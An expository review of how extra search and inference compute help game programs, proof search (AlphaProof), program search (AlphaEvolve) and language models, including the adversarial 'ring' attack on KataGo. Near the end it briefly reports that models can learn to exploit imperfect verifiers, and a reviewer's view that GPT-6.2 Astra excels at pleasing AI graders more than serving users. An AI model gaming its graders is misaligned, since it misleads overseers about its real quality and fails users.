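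Other recent programs suggest that search can achieve more than this with so much hidden information. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) reports win rates of up to 80% against the type of algorithm behind DeepNash, in games where more than 10^18 states can be consistent with what the players know. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) describe Obscuro, a search program that is the first to play Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board, at a superhuman level.

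### What changed in each game

| Game | Gain from search with the same policy | What the program had to model |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, two players, SAD | Perfect games up from 56% to 71% with one searcher | Its partner's exact policy |
| Diplomacy without messages | Score up from 20% to 51% against six DipNets | How humans choose their moves |
| Stratego | 123 Elo points | Likely arrangements of hidden pieces, and play by both sides |

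The theoretical guarantees became weaker as well. For Hanabi, Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't lower the expected score by more than

2 · T · Δ · |A| / √N

where T is the length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per move. With 60 turns, 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, this allows a loss of 600 points in a game worth 25. Reducing the limit to one point would take 3.6 billion simulations per move. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but the evidence that it works at practical settings is experimental.

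In seven-player Diplomacy, SearchBot's regret calculation is only guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no one would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Such a pattern may require players to coordinate, as drivers do at a traffic light, but Diplomacy players choose their orders separately. To check whether this mattered, Gray and colleagues combined strategies from independent runs of the search. The combinations were about as close to equilibrium as the individual runs, but this test covers only the turn being searched. piKL converges to an equilibrium, but of a modified game that also rewards players for behaving like humans.

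In Stratego, a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy would still be safe, but Ataraxos's search doesn't compute one. It imitates a single step of further training, which limits how much additional computation can help, and the game is far too large for anyone to measure the program's exploitability. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for a weakness. He won only one of the 20 games, but that is too small a sample to rule out a weakness that more systematic testing might find.

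## Go programs that lose to adversarial play despite deep search

Most of the results so far come from games against opponents trying to play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent that plays Go badly but still beats KataGo in most games, even when KataGo runs millions of simulations per move. This is the clearest case of search failing to correct errors a network learned in training.

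### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, keeping its weights fixed. Their adversary, a much smaller network, started from random weights and learned from games against KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During its own search it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so an attacker must be able to query the network but doesn't need to see its weights. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo and ended against the full network at 131,072 simulations per move.

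The first adversary trained against KataGo could beat only its raw network, without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used here, hopeless stones still on the board count as alive. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass too early. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games, but KataGo could stop it by running 32 simulations per move.

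Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary exploits a weakness that search does not remove, but it otherwise plays at a novice level. It ranked around 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on the KGS server and lost to a member of the team who was new to Go.

### The ring

In Go, stones never move, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills the last empty points beside it. This captures the whole ring and decides the game.

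A human would see this coming and could usually prevent it by capturing the small group inside. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189. In games like this, its estimate typically stays above 99% and collapses just before the capture, often one move before.

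David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring the information keeps circling, so the network may count the same points several times and rate the group as very safe. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a position on an 11×11 board that fits this explanation. Black was winning, but a program with 512 simulations gave White an 80% chance of winning. After the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the program gave White a 1.7% chance.

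People who know the trick can use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on KGS. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Win rates as KataGo searches more

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
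|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout. At 10 million simulations, KataGo needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

KataGo performs about 620 Elo points below the adversary at 4,096 simulations and about 160 below it at 10 million. It gains about 40 points each time the number of simulations doubles, compared with the 150 to 200 that ELF OpenGo gained per doubling in ordinary play, though with smaller searches. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the 40-point figure is approximate.

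Even this gain may overstate how well search protects KataGo, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the raw network, and its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. An older version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly won all its test games, but simulating a large search this way takes too much compute to be practical.

### Why more search does not find the danger

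One network supplies both the policy and the value estimate that guide KataGo's search. If that network rates the ring as safe, the policy gives little probability to the moves that would save it, and the value estimate is wrong at every step of the encirclement. As in the chess endgames where Leela's search went wrong, more simulations help only once they get past the misjudged positions, which here means reaching the capture or the moves just before it.

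The number of simulations needed to reach a capture rises steeply with the length of the capturing sequence. If each move in the sequence receives a tenth of the simulations that reach the position before it, a six-move sequence gets one simulation in a million and an eight-move sequence gets one in 100 million. A real search does better because a move that starts to look dangerous attracts more simulations, but the two extra moves still require many more simulations.

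The adversary seems to have learned to use this. Pelrine examined 25 lost games at each of two settings and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo ran 1,600 simulations and 8.4 when it ran 10 million against a later, better-trained adversary.

The team also gave KataGo more search time in ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win. It ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million simulations, it still chose a losing move every time when given 1 billion simulations.

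Search defends much better against attacks that do their damage quickly. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that gets a later KataGo network to give away two stones for nothing, after which a rule against repeating positions prevents KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but its win rate dropped sharply beyond 1,024. The damage always comes a few moves after the mistake, so a moderate search finds it, whereas a ring of stones can be doomed long before it is captured.

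### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and others found artificial games in which deeper search leads to worse play, and called the effect game-tree pathology. Whether it occurs depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed.

Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10% of positions, independently of one another, and the opponent has ten replies to every move. A program that looks one reply ahead judges each move by the opponent's best reply, so it rejects a good move if the evaluator misjudges any of the ten resulting positions. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If exactly one reply refutes the move, the program misses the refutation only when the evaluator misjudges the position after that reply and gets the other nine right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 4%. If good moves and refutable moves are equally common, looking ahead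 raises the error rate from 10% to more than a third.

The example depends on many replies and independent errors. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarizes later work by Nau and colleagues, who found the pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluator that gives only a few distinct values. It is uncommon in real games, though it occurs in some parts of chess. Real games also contain early wins and losses. In a 1985 experiment described in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson found that the pathology disappeared when the evaluator could recognize wins at various depths, not only at the bottom of the tree.

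Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that MCTS can also behave this way, in artificial games where every wrong move loses. Their theorem covers a search of N positions whose exploration constant is at least

c = √(N³ / (2 · ln N))

For 1,000 positions, this value is about 8,500. That is thousands of times larger than a practical setting, so the search would spread its effort almost evenly over good and bad moves. The effect also appeared in experiments on a range of these games, but the experiments don't show that it affects Go.

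KataGo loses for a different reason. Its network misjudges a whole stretch of play around a ring of stones in the same direction, so its errors there are not independent. Search therefore has to increase a lot before it helps much, but the win rates show no evidence that more search makes KataGo's results worse.

### Defences

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 6% of its games against the raw network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

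Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tested two other defences. In one, they alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. Each row of the table shows the results of an adversary trained against the program in that row.

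| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high mainly because the transformer had little training and the adversary's total includes the original attack. Adapting that attack took 409 GPU-days, fewer than the 563 used to train the transformer.

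The defences did work against fixed attacks. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, and its training took far less compute than theirs (282 GPU-days compared with 5,114). But it had learned to handle particular rings. Attackers could beat it again by making small changes to the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which make no difference to a human defender.

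Some attacks on this defender rarely worked once it searched more. Two new adversaries won 81% and 91% of games when it used 512 simulations, but only about 5% when it used 4,096. The adversary in the table still won 42% at 65,536 simulations, so more search made successful attacks harder to find but did not eliminate them.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 is therefore no reason to assume the problem is gone, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve it. They suspect that self-play training is the cause. Rings are rare in normal games, and when one appears in self-play, both sides misjudge it the same way, so neither learns to attack it.

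### Average strength and worst-case strength

These results are consistent with the earlier measurements of search. At 4,096 simulations, the 2022 KataGo network has an estimated rating of about 5,100, more than 1,200 points above the highest rating any human had reached. That rating measures its strength against ordinary opponents. The adversary's win rate is closer to a measure of exploitability, but it gives only a lower bound, as the attacker's winnings did in the poker tests.

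A Go program can become stronger in ordinary games while becoming more vulnerable to an adversary. As the transformer trained, it played ordinary games better but lost more often to the original adversary. A beginner who nervously defends everything might save the ring of stones without understanding the danger.

Search did improve both, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it is a useful way to make a program more robust, but that no practical amount of search makes it fully robust. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring this benefit by comparing how fast a program's results improve with search against an attacker and against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Against the strongest adversaries, all the defended programs needed more search to win than to beat copies of themselves.

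The searches that made poker blueprint strategies much less exploitable ran to the end of the hand, so they used no learned value estimate that an opponent could exploit. In most games, KataGo's search has to stop long before the end and rely on its network's value estimates.

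## Proofs and programs: open-ended search with an automatic checker

KataGo loses to the ring attack because its search stops early and relies on its network's evaluation of the position. A program searching for a mathematical proof can continue until it finds a complete one, and a computer can then check every step. The search is difficult because the next step of a proof can be any of an unlimited number of lines of text, whereas a Go player chooses among at most 362 moves. Possible computer programs are also too numerous to list, but a computer can run each candidate and score the result.

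### A proof as a one-player game

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Its users prove a theorem with commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of remaining goals. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's program AlphaProof, which treats this process as a game.

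| Board game | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|
| Position | The facts established so far and the goals that remain |
| Move | A tactic, written as text |
| Rules | Lean runs the tactic or rejects it |
| End of the game | No goals remain |
| Result | −1 for each step in the longest branch of the proof |
| Opponent | None |

Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic splits it into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n, and the proof needs both. If the even case takes three more steps and the odd case takes five, the position is worth −5, because only the longest branch counts. This scoring rule favors splits into parts of similar difficulty.

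AlphaProof has no opponent, so it needs only one successful line of play and never has to commit to a move. It keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position. A bad value estimate can waste time, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof.

However, Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Hubert and colleagues found errors in two public collections of formal problems, including statements in one that were false or started from contradictory assumptions. Their own translation model correctly formalized 60% of a set of 50 olympiad problems on the first try, but only 33% of the combinatorics problems in that set.

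### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters that reads the current position, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. It first learned from code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. For the main phase of training, a language model translated a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs of these and learned from the successful attempts. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's chips running for a day).

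The search picks moves with nearly the same formula as AlphaGo:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s) · P(s,a)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is 0.99^(k − 1), where k is the estimated number of steps left, so a goal one step from completion scores 1 and a goal 50 steps away scores 0.61. The new element is τ, which Hubert and colleagues set to 200. A tactic with a probability of 70% then gets a weight of 0.998, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.977. The search therefore gives the tactics in its tree almost equal weight, and the policy matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree.

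At each new position, the network proposes only six tactics. Lean discards those that fail, and the program merges those that lead to the same position. With the published settings, the search must visit a position about 2,150 times before the network proposes six more. As with Darkforest in Go, the search can miss the right move because the network never proposed it.

When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest. Every part needs a proof, so it makes sense to find out early whether the hardest one is hopeless.

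### What more search added

The team tested AlphaProof on high-school competition problems (miniF2F), 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The budgets are averages per problem.

| Computation per problem | Weights | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | fixed | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
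| 12 TPU-hours | fixed | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | retrained on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | retrained on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first two rows measure search with fixed weights. With 360 times as much computation, the same network solved about 27 more IMO problems and 22 more Putnam problems, a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points per doubling. Even the smallest budget includes some search, so these figures leave out any improvement the first few simulations make over the raw network.

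The gain depended heavily on the subject. On the IMO problems, the larger search raised the share solved from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory and from 44.8% to 53.1% in algebra, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. Combinatorics may have gained less because its problems often need an unusual construction, which the network may rarely propose. The translation model also had trouble with combinatorics, which may have left the network with poorer training problems.

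Training made a larger difference than search. The finished network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations, which versions from earlier in training could not match even with far more search. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the Putnam problems with its smallest budget, compared with 5.3% for the best earlier system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with its largest.

### Training during the attempt

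For the results in the last two rows of the table, AlphaProof kept learning while it worked on a problem. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them and trained a copy of its network on the successes. This training changed the copy's weights, so the improvement did not come from search alone.

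Hubert and colleagues present this method as a way to solve problems that a larger search could not. Their results show that it works, but not how it compares with search using the same amount of computation, because they report results for search alone only up to 12 TPU-hours. With 50 TPU-days, or 100 times as much computation, the method scored 10 points higher on the IMO problems and 6 points higher on the Putnam problems. If search had continued to improve at its earlier rate, it would have gained 8 or 9 points on each from the same increase.

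The 258 IMO problems also took more computation than the main phase of training. At 500 TPU-days per problem, they took 129,000 TPU-days in total.

AlphaProof's best-known result is poor evidence of what fixed weights can do, because it relied on this extra training. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, after training for two to three days on variants of each one. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

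Searches that used little computation did help rule out wrong answers. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, and a language model suggested 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof searched for at most ten minutes per candidate and disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the hardest.

### AlphaEvolve: a fixed language model and a scoring function

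AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, looks for programs instead of proofs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used two of Google's general language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The user supplies a working first program, which can be very simple, and a function that scores any program. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
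2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the chosen program.
4. The scoring function runs the changed program.
5. The new program and its score go into the database.

The language models' weights stay fixed, and any progress within a run accumulates in the database. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which adapts its model's weights to the problem.

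Every candidate in AlphaEvolve is a complete program with a score, so its search, unlike AlphaProof's, doesn't need to estimate the value of unfinished answers. It still has to balance promising candidates against unexplored ones, which it does by keeping programs of different kinds in its database as well as the best ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. Applied recursively to n×n matrices, it takes time proportional to about n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's.

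AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a standard numerical optimization program, and the improved program found this method. To rule out rounding errors, the scoring function rounded every number in a proposed solution to a whole or half number before checking it. The same approach improved the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems that ask for the best possible object of some kind, such as the densest packing of certain shapes. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. For example, on a problem set by Paul Erdős, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

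A scoring function of this kind can confirm that a construction works, but showing that it is the best possible requires a proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for multiplying large matrices is exactly 9/4.

### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested each version on two tasks. Composio's *AlphaEvolve* identifies these as matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). One version gave the language model the same first program every time instead of building on earlier results. Others left background information out of the prompt, allowed changes to only part of the program, or used only a small language model. Each version did worse than the full system.

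The most relevant comparison here is with the version without evolution, which shows that building on earlier candidates helps even when the language model is the same. But that version still generated many programs and kept the best, so it used some search, unlike a raw network, and the comparison doesn't measure the whole benefit of search.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type and attributes the system's results to the combination of its parts rather than to any one part.

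A better language model also gives better results in AlphaEvolve. Its predecessor FunSearch used small models, gained nothing from larger ones and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. However, AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computation scoring a single candidate, so the number of samples is a poor measure of the total computation used. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system usually evolves programs that themselves search for a solution. A few computationally intensive calls to the language model can then direct a large number of lighter computations.

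People contribute to the search too. Google DeepMind (2025) says that most experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting problem descriptions and scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Some of the improvement comes from the researchers when they change the scoring function between runs.

More recent systems leave more of the search to the model. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides which earlier attempts to read and what to try next, and only the scoring remains fixed.

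### Long runs in 2026

In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed more than 15 years earlier. The conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. It follows that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that most researchers had not expected such speedups to exist.

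According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model and completed a proof during the third day. Lean verified the proof. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. PSI gives the run's length but not the number of instances or their cost.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log(n)), which grows more slowly than any exponential. He does not say how much computation OpenAI used to find the algorithm.

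The most informative figures come from a collection of 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. According to Aaronson, OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to its latest internal model, which solved roughly a tenth of them and used an average of three hours of GPT Pro-level computation on each one it solved. If the failed attempts took equally long, the model used about 32 hours of computation per solution. Other results took far more. One, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computation.

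Lean also played a different role in these results than in AlphaProof, where it tests every step and so guides the search. Only some of the 372 results came with a Lean proof, and a certificate for a finished proof doesn't show that Lean helped to find it. The certificates still matter because Lean catches mistakes like the sign error that forced OpenAI to retract a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

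None of these accounts includes results for the same model with a small budget, so it is unclear how much of the achievement is due to search. A good comparison would be to run the model on the same 4,000 problems for three minutes each. If it still solved several hundred, most of the achievement would be due to training. Three hours is a modest amount of computation for problems that specialists had failed to solve for years, which suggests that training accounts for a large part of the success. But the model may need most of those three hours, just as KataGo's network needs search to go from professional to superhuman play.

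## Language models: sampling, voting and trained reasoning

Language models can use extra inference compute in two ways. A developer can add a procedure around a finished model without changing it, such as sampling many answers and picking the most common one. A developer can also train the model to write out long reasoning before it answers. That training changes the weights, so the improvement it brings counts as a gain from retraining. After training, however, users can choose how long the model reasons about each question without changing the weights.

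### Drawing many answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, this comes to 40% for ten answers and 99.4% for 100.

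The formula applies to a single question, and using it with the average p of a whole test gives far too high a result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 0.1% chance on the other half, an average of about 10%. With that average, the formula predicts at least one right answer on 65% of the questions with ten tries and on nearly all of them with 100. The real figures are 45% and 55%, because extra tries barely help on the hard half.

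A correct answer among a hundred samples helps only if someone can identify it. A proof checker such as Lean can identify correct formal proofs. Majority voting needs no checker because it returns the most common answer. According to Brown, voting raised the score of Minerva, a 2022 Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain stopped before 100 samples.

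Voting levels off because a large enough vote always picks the model's most probable answer. Suppose the model gives only two different answers, and the right one has a probability of 60%. A vote among 101 samples is then right about 98% of the time, and more samples can add almost nothing. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, voting lowers accuracy from 40% with a single sample to 35% with three and only 2% with 101. Voting also doesn't suit questions without short answers, since two good essays or programs rarely match word for word.

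### An imperfect verifier sets a ceiling

Most tasks have neither an exact checker nor a short answer that samples can agree on. For these tasks, the usual approach is to draw answers until one passes a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program or a second language model acting as a judge. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that the verifier's mistakes limit what this approach can achieve, however much computation is used.

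Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

This expression does not depend on the number of samples. With p = 5% and f = 2%, the share is 72%. The table shows how often the procedure returns a right or wrong answer as the number of samples grows.

| Samples allowed | Right answer, perfect verifier | Right answer, imperfect verifier | Wrong answer, imperfect verifier |
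|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 28% |
| No limit | 100% | 72% | 28% |

A model that is right 80% of the time on its first try would beat this weaker model, however many samples the weaker one drew. A better verifier would raise that limit. If it passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, 98% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

KataGo's losses to the ring attack also came from an evaluator's mistake, but a deep enough search could sometimes continue past the misjudged positions and find the capture. Sampling more answers never overcomes a verifier's mistake in this way, because the verifier applies the same flawed standard to each new answer.

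Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each comes with its own tests, and other researchers had added a much larger set. Stroebl's team used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set to check whether programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it still passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

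Among the programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-try accuracy even with unlimited sampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The wrong programs that passed were also harder to read, with worse naming and commenting.

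### Why extra attempts can lower the total

A wrong program that passes its tests can do more damage than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. These figures don't account for the computation used.

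This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, even though each attempt at a given task has the same odds. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, a model solves easy ones 80% of the time and hard ones 1% of the time, the verifier passes 2% of wrong answers, and the penalty is one point. The average score is 0.39 with one attempt, peaks at 0.48 with three, and falls to 0.34 with 100. After three attempts almost all the easy tasks are finished, so further attempts go mostly to hard ones, where two thirds of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

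The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. With a low penalty, Code Llama could usefully make many more attempts than the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The models are also old, and people wrote the tests. In practice a language model would often have to write them, which could let more wrong programs through and reject correct ones.

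### Tree search on a board game model

A procedure can also evaluate an answer before it is complete. In Tree of Thoughts, a language model suggests several next steps, a scorer (often the same model) rates them, and the procedure continues from the best. AlphaProof works similarly, but Lean rejects its invalid steps. When a language model does the scoring, tree search shares the weakness of any method with an imperfect verifier, and it relies on that verifier at every step.

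Board games make it possible to test such a search with exact results. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini models, using only games written out as text. Given a position, MAV lists the legal moves and estimates the winning chances after each. It can also write out the position that a move leads to, so the search can run without a separate program for the rules. If the model's output breaks the required format, the search gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

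They then put MAV inside an AlphaZero-style tree search and left its weights unchanged.

| Simulations per move | Chess (Elo) | Connect Four (Elo) | Hex (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | – | – |

Search helped in Connect Four, Hex and chess. Each game has its own strength scale, and in Connect Four and Hex, zero is the strength of a simple tree search with random playouts. In chess, the first 100 simulations added only 65 points, and after that each doubling added about 50. The player without search already compares the value estimates for every legal move, so these gains come from looking further ahead.

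The gains in Connect Four and Hex are slightly overstated, because the players without search used MAV's estimates in a cruder way that lowered the chess rating by about 50 points. In Hex, an ordinary game program had to supply the rules, since MAV had not learned to track positions well enough. The chess ratings are based on Stockfish's results in fast games, for which MAV with search would be too slow.

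The experiment shows that tree search can improve a language model without changing its weights when the model has good value estimates. MAV learned its estimates from game engines such as Stockfish, and it can't hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues say it is still an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation.

They also had the model do the search itself, writing out a tree of moves and replies as text before choosing a move. In one position, the model initially ranked a quiet move highest, but after following its three best candidates one step further, it found the only winning move, a capture. The model played better when it wrote larger trees. It could search this way only after further training in which 40% of the examples were written-out searches, so part of the gain came from new weights.

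### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and its successors do something similar in ordinary language. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Earlier models could reason step by step if a user asked them to, which improved their answers, but nobody had trained them to do it well.

The training behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, shows the principle. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks the final results. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

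advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right ones. Brown points out that accuracy and answer length grew together during this training, as the model learned to use more inference compute.

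Comparing a reasoning model with an older model that answers immediately measures the combined effect of new training and longer thinking. To isolate the effect of inference compute, researchers have to run the same reasoning model at several compute budgets. Even then, its results with little or no reasoning are not a neutral baseline, because its training relied on the extra computation, just as the training of AlphaGo Zero's network relied on search.

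Reasoning times have grown quickly. Brown says that o1 reasoned for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Systems that coordinate many model calls now run for days or weeks. A model has to write a single chain of thought in order, which becomes slow as the chain gets longer. Sampling many answers in parallel is faster, but Brown says it is a less effective use of the same amount of computation.

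Stroebl and colleagues warn that imperfect verifiers can also cause problems in training, where a model may learn to exploit a verifier's flaws instead of solving the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes something like this in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it extremely capable on hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wants. His account is a reviewer's impression and doesn't establish that training against graders caused the behaviour.

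Trained reasoning seems to help with some tasks that no program can check. Brown told Latent Space he was surprised that people doubt this, because OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, does very well even though it has no easily verifiable measure of success. Its popularity is fair evidence that it is useful, but doesn't show how much of its quality comes from longer reasoning.

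### How good the model must already be

Brown told Latent Space that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, so the same approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The podcast's hosts suggest that reasoning models could not have come before GPT-4, but note that nobody has tested this. The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an edited conversation between Brown and the researcher Francois Chaubard, includes a similar remark that combining a thousand queries to GPT-3 would not have produced anything substantially more intelligent.

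One good reason to expect such a condition is that errors accumulate over a long argument. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it completes a 50-step argument correctly 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 61%. A modest improvement in the underlying model can therefore make long reasoning useful when it wasn't before.

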